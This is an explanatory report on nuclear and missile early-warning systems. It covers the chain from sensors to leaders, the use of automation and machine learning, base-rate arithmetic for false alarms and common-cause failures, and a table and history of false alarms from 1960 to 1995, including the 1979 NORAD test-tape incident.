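# Automated Warning, False Alarms and Damage Assessment in Military Crises

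## How a warning reaches a national leader

In military use, early warning means detecting and assessing an attack while there is still time to respond. An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that do this. The largest such systems date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. Software usually sorts the sensor data first, then people assess it and pass their judgement to the president or prime minister, who does not observe the attack first hand. Leaders learn the results of a strike they have ordered in much the same way.

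A false alarm is a report of an attack or threat that does not exist. A miss is a real attack or threat that a warning system does not report. Attack assessment means judging an incoming attack's size, origin and likely targets. Damage assessment means judging what a strike destroyed and what the target can still do.

A crew that sets its detectors to react to fainter signals will miss fewer real launches but get more false alarms from glare and interference. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces, acknowledged this tradeoff in a 2011 instruction on missile warning. The instruction lets crews adjust the balance, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". STRATCOM may since have replaced the instruction, though Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that the main design it describes still holds.

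Warnings can be tactical or strategic. Tactical warning means that an attack is under way, and it comes from sensors that have picked up missiles or aircraft. Strategic warning means that an attack may be coming. It is usually based on intelligence about preparations, such as mobile missile launchers leaving their bases, and can arrive minutes, days or longer before any fighting. The terms can be confusing because American documents also use "strategic missile warning" for the detection of missiles already flying towards North America, which is tactical warning of a strategic attack. Officers who already expect an attack because of strategic warning may read an ambiguous sensor report differently from officers who do not. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a handbook chapter on nuclear command, control and communications, also allows for intelligence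 that corroborates sensor data.

### From launch to conference call

The American warning chain begins with satellites that detect the intense heat of a missile's booster. Since 1970 the United States has kept infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each stays over the same part of the globe. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* traces these satellites from the Defense Support Program of 1970 to its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which the Pentagon began developing in the mid-1990s. Crews must distinguish a missile's infrared signal from those that aurora, solar glare and aircraft afterburners can produce. Two satellites that view a plume from different angles can locate it in three dimensions, so for regional warning STRATCOM rates an area as fully covered only when it has this "stereo"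 view.

The satellites' data go to Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Computers there combine them into event reports, and operators release the reports that meet set criteria. A first report covers little more than whether there was one launch or several, from which country, and which areas are at risk.

Most of what the satellites detect is not a missile. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, has reported more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These are candidate tracks for crews to examine and mostly discard, not warnings to a president. The ratio is rough. The two figures imply five or six real launches a month, but Hayes, citing a 2025 video, gives six to 20 missiles for a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts cannot be of the same thing.

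Minutes after satellites detect a launch, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England pick up the missile. A radar measures an object's position from reflected radio waves, and its computers use the object's path to predict where it will land. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists what one type of station passed on: the type of object, its launch time, the predicted time and place of impact, and the operator's confidence in the report.

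The system uses both instruments because the same cause will seldom fool them together. Sunlight that dazzles an infrared sensor, for example, does not create a radar echo. Military writers use the term "dual phenomenology" for the requirement that two sensors using different physics confirm an attack. Sources differ on how strict this requirement is. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says only that two such sources help to clarify the situation and make the assessment as credible as possible. The 1985 account makes an explicit exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source. Dual phenomenology therefore looks more like a strong norm than a mechanism that physically blocks an unconfirmed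 warning.

These sensors would have trouble detecting some attacks. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, judged that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coasts would probably reach their targets undetected. Present satellites also have trouble identifying and tracking hypersonic weapons, which is one reason for the constellation of at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites that GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, has examined.

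Satellite and radar reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command. Its staff check whether the reports describe the same event, contact the sensor sites to test whether the data are valid, and work out whether the missile threatens North America. The NORAD commander then judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The Department of Defense describes this assessment as a combination of sensor information and the commander's own view of its validity. Regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies elsewhere, and STRATCOM does so if a regional commander cannot.

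Troops within reach of short-range missiles cannot wait for a report to be verified, so the military uses what it calls assured warning. The first crew to detect a launch tells the troops and the Missile Warning Center at the same time, and the centre establishes afterwards whether the report was true. STRATCOM accepts more false reports so that warnings arrive sooner. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send such a report. In a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one, which removes a safeguard against accidental release at the time when a false report could do most harm. The regional and national warning systems both use data from Buckley's satellites but apply quite different standards of proof.

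While NORAD assesses the warning, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opens a conference call. In the 1985 account, this is a missile display conference, a routine response to foreign launches. More worrying events lead to a threat assessment conference, and firm signs of attack lead to a missile attack conference. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026; a different author from Hayes) describes scripted calls over secure lines that connect the command centres with the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to a 1985 thesis that Hayes cites, only six events of that era led to a threat assessment conference.

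In Global Zero's unofficial timeline, warning teams report by the fourth minute whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear threat. If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president within about five more minutes, and STRATCOM's commander then briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses. The president receives a confidence level, a short spoken description and a set of options rather than the underlying infrared readings and radar tracks.

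### Software and machine learning in the chain

Warning systems have used automation from the start. Hays traces it from SAGE, an air-defence network begun in the early 1950s whose computers turned radar data into aircraft tracks, to the first missile-warning radars and infrared satellites, which relied on automatic processing to separate missiles from clutter. Saltini and colleagues write that today's computers generate and classify an initial alert when a heat signature or trajectory exceeds a preset threshold. Other software deletes the second copy of a message that arrives by two routes. Crews therefore never see everything the sensors collect, and much of what appears on their screens depends on rules that engineers wrote in advance.

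People still outperform some of this automation. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a military profile from March 2026, says one operator beat an automated task every time, making missile reports faster and more accurate. The profile is promotional and gives no trial data, but it does compare human and automated reporting in a working unit.

With machine learning, engineers fit the detector to example data, such as records of past launches and past clutter, instead of writing a threshold by hand. The public evidence that US missile warning now uses such methods is thin. The clearest documented case of operational use is a ground system called FORGE. On September 23, 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new FORGE software for processing infrared data. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, credited the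 software with gains in speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack, but the evidence that it uses machine learning is a statement from the contractor, SciTec. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, quotes SciTec's executive director, Matt McHugh, as saying that the delivery has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive. McHugh's statement includes no figures for false alarms or misses, and his phrase could cover anything from cleaning up an image to judging whether a hot spot is a missile.

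C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that the defence company Northrop Grumman was refining software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, intended for SBIRS. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that the software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gave 2025 as the planned start of operations. At the Space Force's ratio, an 80% cut would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real launch. The 80% figure also does not measure how often the software rejects real launches. In November 2026, Agahi still treated the software's success as an open question.

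Other uses are still being tested or have only been requested. The Missile Defense Agency has tested algorithms that pick missile trajectories out of clutter, according to Hays. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, asked companies for software that would combine radar, video, satellite imagery and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. It wanted results on screen within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the alerts are meant to support both fully automated workflows and ones that involve an analyst. Such software, which combines many types of data to judge whether a threat is forming or under way, is called warning analytics and would apply to both strategic and tactical warning. The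 Pentagon has not yet fielded it. Military leaders also want AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, which Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* described in September 2026 as still taking shape.

Even less is documented about the steps closer to the president. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include the warning chain, but his statement leaves open how much of the information a machine may have filtered before the human receives it.

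Some analysts think that integration has already gone further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, though in general terms. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that integration is under way, but acknowledge inferring much of this from public hints. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, which is little indication of what systems warning centres use. They may well be right, but the systems are classified and their conclusion remains an inference.

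### The two questions

A leader who receives a warning has to determine whether the attack is real and what it has hit. Attack assessment addresses the first question and damage assessment the second. The Department of Defense defines damage assessment broadly, to include physical damage, loss of function, harm to surroundings and the effect on the enemy's military activity.

Before a strike, planners forecast damage by multiplying the probabilities that a weapon will survive until launch, work reliably, get through defences, and do the required damage if it arrives and detonates. If each of these four probabilities is 90%, the expected chance of success is about 66%. Someone still has to observe the target after the strike to learn what actually happened.

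In a nuclear attack, those observations reach the leader by largely the same route as the warning. Radar tracks supply the predicted points of impact. Space-based sensors detect nuclear detonations, and STRATCOM requires a separate assessment of each one, whatever officers concluded about earlier missiles or explosions. Hays suggests that AI could speed up this work by combining satellite, radar and signals intelligence into estimates of which forces survive, but this remains a proposal. Assessing conventional strikes requires other evidence, above all images of the target, but that evidence also passes through sensors, software and analysts before it reaches the leader.

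An error early in the chain can make both the warning and the damage assessment wrong. STRATCOM's instruction uses the term "double release" for a crew reporting one real missile under two track numbers. If nobody cancels the duplicate, the president hears of two missiles instead of one, and the analysts who later assess the damage start with a record of an impact that never happened.

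## Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

When real events are rare enough, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms, because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one. Space Systems Command's count of about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile event therefore does not necessarily mean that the sensors are poor. The share of alarms that are false depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is the probability of an attack before anyone takes an alarm into account.

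### Signals, noise and the threshold

Engineers developed signal detection theory for electronic signals in the early 1950s, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it using eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma, and the same reasoning applies to missile warning. Suppose a computer scores every hot spot a satellite detects by how closely it resembles a rocket booster. Real launches score higher on average than harmless hot spots, but the two distributions of scores overlap. Some patches of sun glare therefore outscore some missiles, and no rule based only on the score can sort the overlapping cases without error.

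The system scores each case and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold picked by the crew. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false. If there are millions of harmless cases and few real attacks, nearly every alarm may be false.

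Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, radiologists who act on a 5% probability of breast cancer find 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. If they act on a 2% probability, they find 95% of cancers but wrongly flag half of healthy women. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, whereas better evidence raises the curve. The area under the curve measures accuracy, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. It equals the probability that the detector will score a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one.

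People who use the same instrument can have very different false-alarm rates. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks in them. Swets and colleagues plotted the results of the 121 technicians who used ultrasound and found false-alarm rates from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy also differed greatly between bases. A report of a crack was much more likely to be correct from some technicians than from others, but no one could tell from the report alone how reliable it was.

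### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. Call the base rate p, the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F. For any piece of evidence x, let f1(x) be its probability if an attack is under way and f0(x) its probability if not. Silence has an expected cost proportional to p × f1(x) × M, and an alarm has one proportional to (1 − p) × f0(x) × F. An alarm is worth raising when silence would cost more, which rearranges to:

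f1(x) / f0(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × [F / M]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is with an attack than without one. The right side is the optimal threshold. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) with the full formula, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so analysts can find the best setting on the graph.

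If an attack has a probability of 1 in 10 million and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the evidence must be about 10 million times more probable in an attack than without one to justify an alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the requirement drops to about 10,000. Nobody has an agreed figure for the harm from either error in a nuclear crisis, yet any fixed threshold implies a ratio between them. CREATE (2022), a risk research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this criticism of airport security, where officials' procedures contain an unstated trade-off that may neither maximise safety nor be acceptable to everyone affected. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning devices have commonly specified a high hit rate in the contract but no false-alarm rate.

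A warning system can also use several thresholds, with a minor response at the lowest and a drastic one at the highest. STRATCOM's assured warning for troops fits this logic, since taking cover unnecessarily does little harm, and so do the conference calls. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a study of inadvertent nuclear war, give US figures for 1977 to 1983. Each year there were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. There were no known missile attack conferences. Display conferences were routine, so not all of them were false alarms, but the figures show how few events passed each step.

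### How often an alarm is true

A leader needs to know the probability of an attack given an alarm. Bayes' rule supplies it from the hit rate h, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (h × p) / [h × p + f × (1 − p)]

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the probability that an attack begins in any ten-minute window is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 quiet windows, or about once in two years. Over ten million windows, or about 190 years, the expected totals are one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and 100 false alarms. About 1% of alarms would therefore be real.

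The alarm still raises the probability of attack almost 100,000-fold, which amply justifies waking people up and checking other sensors. It would justify an irreversible response only if missing a real attack were at least about 100 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to real detectors of rare events. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a machine for finding plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Swets and colleagues report an estimate that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found. Those figures imply about one bomb in 95 million bags.

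### A second sensor and a shared fault

With a second sensor that has the same rates, a warning system could count only alarms that both sensors give in the same window. If their errors are independent, the probability of a false double alarm is 1 in 100,000 squared, or 1 in 10 billion, and a double alarm is real about 99.9% of the time. This is the calculation behind dual phenomenology. The system would miss slightly more real attacks, because the chance of detection falls from 99% with one sensor to 98% with two. A strict two-sensor rule would also miss every attack by a weapon that one type of sensor cannot detect.

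Suppose next that a single fault, such as a bad circuit in a shared computer, triggers both alarms once in a million windows, or about once in 19 years. That is far less often than either sensor gives a false alarm on its own, but it lowers the chance that a double alarm is real from 99.9% to about 9%.

| Invented case | Base rate per window | False alarms per window | Chance that an alarm is real |
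|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Shared fault, but each sensor has a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, each with ten times the false alarms | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 91% |
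| One sensor in a crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

Making each sensor ten times better barely helps the pair with the shared fault, because that fault causes almost all of the pair's false double alarms. Two much worse sensors that err independently are far more trustworthy. When a system requires confirmation, independence therefore matters more than the quality of the individual sensors.

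When one fault makes supposedly independent components err together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as multiple failures "from shared root causes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also counts hidden defects that would have made the components fail if they had been needed. Such defects can go unnoticed for years. The NRC notes that when it finds a deficiency at a plant, the increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk. The lecture slides *Common Cause Failure* give the example of ten components that each fail 1% of the time. If the components are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 100 billion billion. If just 1% of each component's failures come from a shared cause, the probability rises to about 1 in 10,000.

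According to a summary of a 1987 study by Carter in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day, but a failure mode they share could make the system defeat itself. Shared faults have caused serious false alarms, and software that merges data before analysts compare them can create new shared faults.

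The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to multiplying component reliabilities at all. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that modern systems often fail when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced normal, expected signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as touchdown and shut off the engines. A table of component failure rates would not have revealed the danger. Similarly, a satellite and a radar can work on different physical principles and still feed software that combines their reports wrongly. Leveson's objection is a strong reason to distrust the 99.9% figure for any real system, though it supports the more basic point that the shared parts of a system need the closest scrutiny. Adding more parts does not always help either. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns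 that extra guards at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce.

### What a crisis does to the calculation

If a crisis raises the probability of attack to 1 in 10,000 per window, an alarm from the same single sensor is real about 91% of the time, solely because the base rate is higher.

If the base rate has risen that far, the leader is right to take the alarm more seriously. The danger comes from overestimating the base rate. If the true base rate is 1 in a million but the leader believes it is 1 in 10,000, the leader will be 91% confident in an alarm that has a 9% chance of being real. More precise sensor readings would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the leader's view of the adversary.

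According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD once gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and needed positive indications from only two of them for a high-confidence assessment of attack. High tension could have supplied one indication and a false alarm the other, so together they could have looked like a confirmed attack. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the loss of a sensor to presumed enemy action as a positive sign of attack.

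Bayes' rule requires analysts to combine intelligence about the adversary with sensor data, but a fixed two-out-of-three vote is a crude way to do so. Intelligence that tensions are high this week cannot confirm that missiles are in the air now. Analysts may also count that intelligence twice, first by letting it influence how they read an ambiguous image and then by citing it as separate support for that reading. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its effect on the final estimate.

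With the invented rates, the chance of at least one false alarm from a single sensor during a 30-day crisis is about 4%, while the chance of a false double alarm from two independent sensors is about 1 in 2 million. A rule that accepts an alarm from one sensor in a crisis therefore removes most of the protection against false alarms when leaders are most ready to believe that an attack is happening.

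Governments might accept that loss to gain time. Launch on warning means ordering retaliation on sensor reports, before any warhead has landed. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use the term more narrowly for a policy that requires reports from only one type of sensor, either satellites or radars. They call a policy that requires both "launch under attack", which takes longer but rules out more false alarms. They assume that the United States and Russia would switch from launch under attack to launch on warning in a crisis, though they acknowledge debate about this. Marsh, a US naval officer, found in the thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* that accidental war was not very probable with launch under attack but significantly more likely with launch on warning.

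In the base case of Barrett and colleagues' model, crises account for about half of the total risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The model's most likely assumption is one crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, so about half of the risk falls in well under 1% of the time. The mean estimate of the total risk is 2% per year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 7%. Because the interval is so wide, the model is more useful for comparing policies than for giving any single figure for the risk.

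### Nobody knows the base rate

Engineers can measure a sensor's false-alarm rate by running it for long enough, but there is no comparable record for the probability of a nuclear attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a well-understood detector will give a false alarm today is due to randomness, while uncertainty about how likely an adversary is to attack today is mostly due to lack of knowledge. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy".

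Experts disagree widely about how likely a nuclear attack is. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, reviews a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 29%. Historical statistics are also hard to use for this estimate. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* rejects one candidate, a power law for the severity of wars, because the area under its curve is unbounded and so cannot represent a probability.

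Not knowing the base rate of attack barely weakens the conclusion that most peacetime alarms are false. Scouras reports an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban one would lead to nuclear use at between 0.2% and 1%. At those rates, a lone alarm from the hypothetical sensor would be real about 0.4% to 2% of the time. The survey's mean answer would raise this to about 6%, even if every attack it covers were a missile strike on the country with the sensor. A lone alarm would be as likely true as false only if that country could expect an attack about every two years.

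In a crisis, the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the estimated chance of an attack. President Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100 when he wrote about it 26 years later. If we treat both estimates as chances of a missile attack, spread evenly over 13 days, an alarm from the invented sensor would be about 96% likely to be real on Kennedy's lower figure and about 35% on Bundy's. Scouras thinks the evidence could support either man's estimate.

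Averaging the possible rates of attack does not remove the problem, because the highest rate dominates the average. Suppose a leader is 90% sure that the peacetime rate of 1 in 10 million still applies, but sees a 10% chance that the crisis rate of 1 in 10,000 applies instead. That modest suspicion that the enemy is about to strike makes a single alarm about 50% likely to be real, when it would otherwise nearly always be false.

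A leader can also underestimate the base rate. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an attacker could exploit a watch officer's belief that a surprise strike is improbable, for instance by leading operators to mistake a high-altitude nuclear explosion for a meteorite. An enemy could also deliberately cause false alarms to make crews reluctant to declare an emergency. Lowering everyone's estimate of the risk would therefore make crews more likely to miss some real attacks.

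More independent evidence is a better answer, because strong evidence makes the base rate matter less. If two sensors were truly independent, an alarm from both would still be real about 91% of the time even if the peacetime base rate were 100 times lower than assumed. Collecting that evidence takes time, so *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) models an analyst who must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. Waiting is far more practical for an analyst watching troops gather than for a crew tracking a missile.

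### Voting on retaliation

The same theory can describe both the alarm and the decision to retaliate. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) considers an alliance whose four members jointly own a deterrent, which no alliance currently does, and each vote for or against retaliation. The hit rate is the probability that the alliance retaliates after an attack, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it retaliates when its supposed attacker has done nothing.

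Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 invented sets of probabilities. Equal votes did best, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.93, and a single decider did worst, at 0.72. The best threshold for equal votes was two votes out of four. Across 13 of the sets (excluding one in which members were almost guessing), the alliance retaliated on average 92% of the time when attacked and 12% of the time when not.

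That 12% false-alarm rate is worrying if attacks are rare. If one in every 100 incidents put to a vote is a real attack by the suspected country, about 93% of the alliance's retaliations would be mistakes. Aambø chose the threshold by maximising the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a measure that ignores both the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. At a base rate of one in 100, this measure gives the right threshold only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a mistaken retaliation.

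Requiring more votes would reduce false alarms if members err independently. In the most favourable of the 14 sets, each member votes to retaliate 85% of the time after an attack and 5% of the time without one. By Aambø's formula, an alliance that requires two of four votes would answer 99% of real attacks and have a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Requiring all four votes would cut the false-alarm rate to about six in a million, but the alliance would then answer only 52% of real attacks.

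Aambø calls the assumption of independence "highly unlikely" in practice, because allies share intelligence and influence one another. If one mistaken report persuaded all four members in 1 of every 100 harmless incidents, an alliance that requires unanimity would retaliate wrongly about 1,600 times as often as the calculation that assumes independence predicts.

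## How older warning systems raised false alarms and how they were caught

The best-documented false alarms came from legacy sensors, which raise alarms according to fixed, hand-written rules, and from the computers that carried their data to the command posts. The seven main cases date from 1960 to 1995. In four, a sensor reacted to something harmless. In two, NORAD computers displayed missiles that no sensor had detected. In the seventh, Soviet missiles were in flight, but not towards North America. Several cases involved Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based nuclear missiles.

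| Date and cause | What the display showed | How long doubt lasted | How far the alert went | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960: Moon echoes at the Thule radar | A missile attack | Briefly | A report of an attack | Staff quickly recognised the error |
| October 3, 1979: unexplained track at the Mount Hebo radar | One submarine missile, due to land off Oregon | Several minutes | Threat assessment conference | No second radar saw it, and the time of impact was passing |
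| November 9, 1979: test data at NORAD | A mass attack | Six to eight minutes | Threat assessment conference; fighters and the president's flying command post took off | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| March 15, 1980: Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands | A missile that might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon | Five minutes | Threat assessment conference; SAC changed its readiness | The missiles came down in Kamchatka |
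| June 3, 1980: failed chip at NORAD | From 2 to 2,020 missiles, varying between posts | Minutes for most officers; 32 until the conference closed | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started their engines | No sensor data, and the posts' counts disagreed |
| September 26, 1983: sunlight on Soviet satellite sensors | Several missiles from the United States | Minutes | The alarm apparently reached the Soviet General Staff | No launch in the satellite picture, and the duty officer's judgement |
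| January 25, 1995: Norwegian research rocket | One large rocket | Unclear | A command centre in Moscow; any further step is in dispute | Unclear |

### Harmless objects and a real launch

In October 1960 the new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. Radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and a computer that matches it with a pulse sent later will place the object much too close. Staff soon understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings.

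The Mount Hebo alarm is better documented because Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the telephone. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call with Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

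Waiting until the predicted time of impact is a reliable test of a warning, but a country can use it only if it is willing to accept the hit if the missile is real. In this case the report was of a single missile heading for open sea. "High confidence" in a radar track also did not mean that an attack was under way. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and the track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit.

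Investigators never clearly established what the Mount Hebo radar detected. Two days after the alarm, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that nobody had found a malfunction. A falling Soviet space object had come to look less likely as the cause, partly because the software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, attributed the detection to a rocket body in a low orbit that was close to decay. They did not explain what had settled the earlier doubt.

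Scientists launched the Norwegian rocket of 1995 from Andøya towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators probably never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the site before. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest account of what is known about the incident.

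President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that links Russia's leaders in an emergency, to talk to his commanders during the incident. Many accounts rely on that statement. Podvig doubts it because no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the launch. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, though Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Norway later changed how it notifies other countries of launches, an easy fix for what was probably an administrative failure.

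In the Kuril Islands case, the sensors correctly detected the launches, but it was unclear where the missiles were going. Early in a flight, computers have too few measurements to predict a single point of impact, so they calculate an area of possible ones, which officers call a threat fan. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces fired missiles from near the islands during training, and the fan for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference call began, and that the president's flying command post started to roll as the call began. The call ended five minutes later, once staff had determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have been able to avoid the conference but that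 calling it was prudent. He mentioned two missiles, whereas Hart and Goldwater counted four.

### Test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The picture was realistic because it came from a test scenario. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) says it had the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received the same picture at the same time, so an officer who phoned another command post to compare screens would have heard what seemed like confirmation. This makes the incident a clear example of a common-cause failure.

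Some satellite and radar data went straight to SAC and the Pentagon without passing through the affected computers, and this data exposed the error. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. In a memo to Carter that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds, and that the conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time between the first test data and NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the flying command post had taken off, the command post without the president.

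NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. Pentagon briefings at the time led newspapers to report that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

The best-known story about the alarm is doubtful too. Robert Gates, a White House official who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates heard the story second-hand and placed it in November 1979. The hour and the numbers fit the June 1980 alarm at least as well, which began at 2:26 a.m. and had counts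 that rose from 200 to 2,020.

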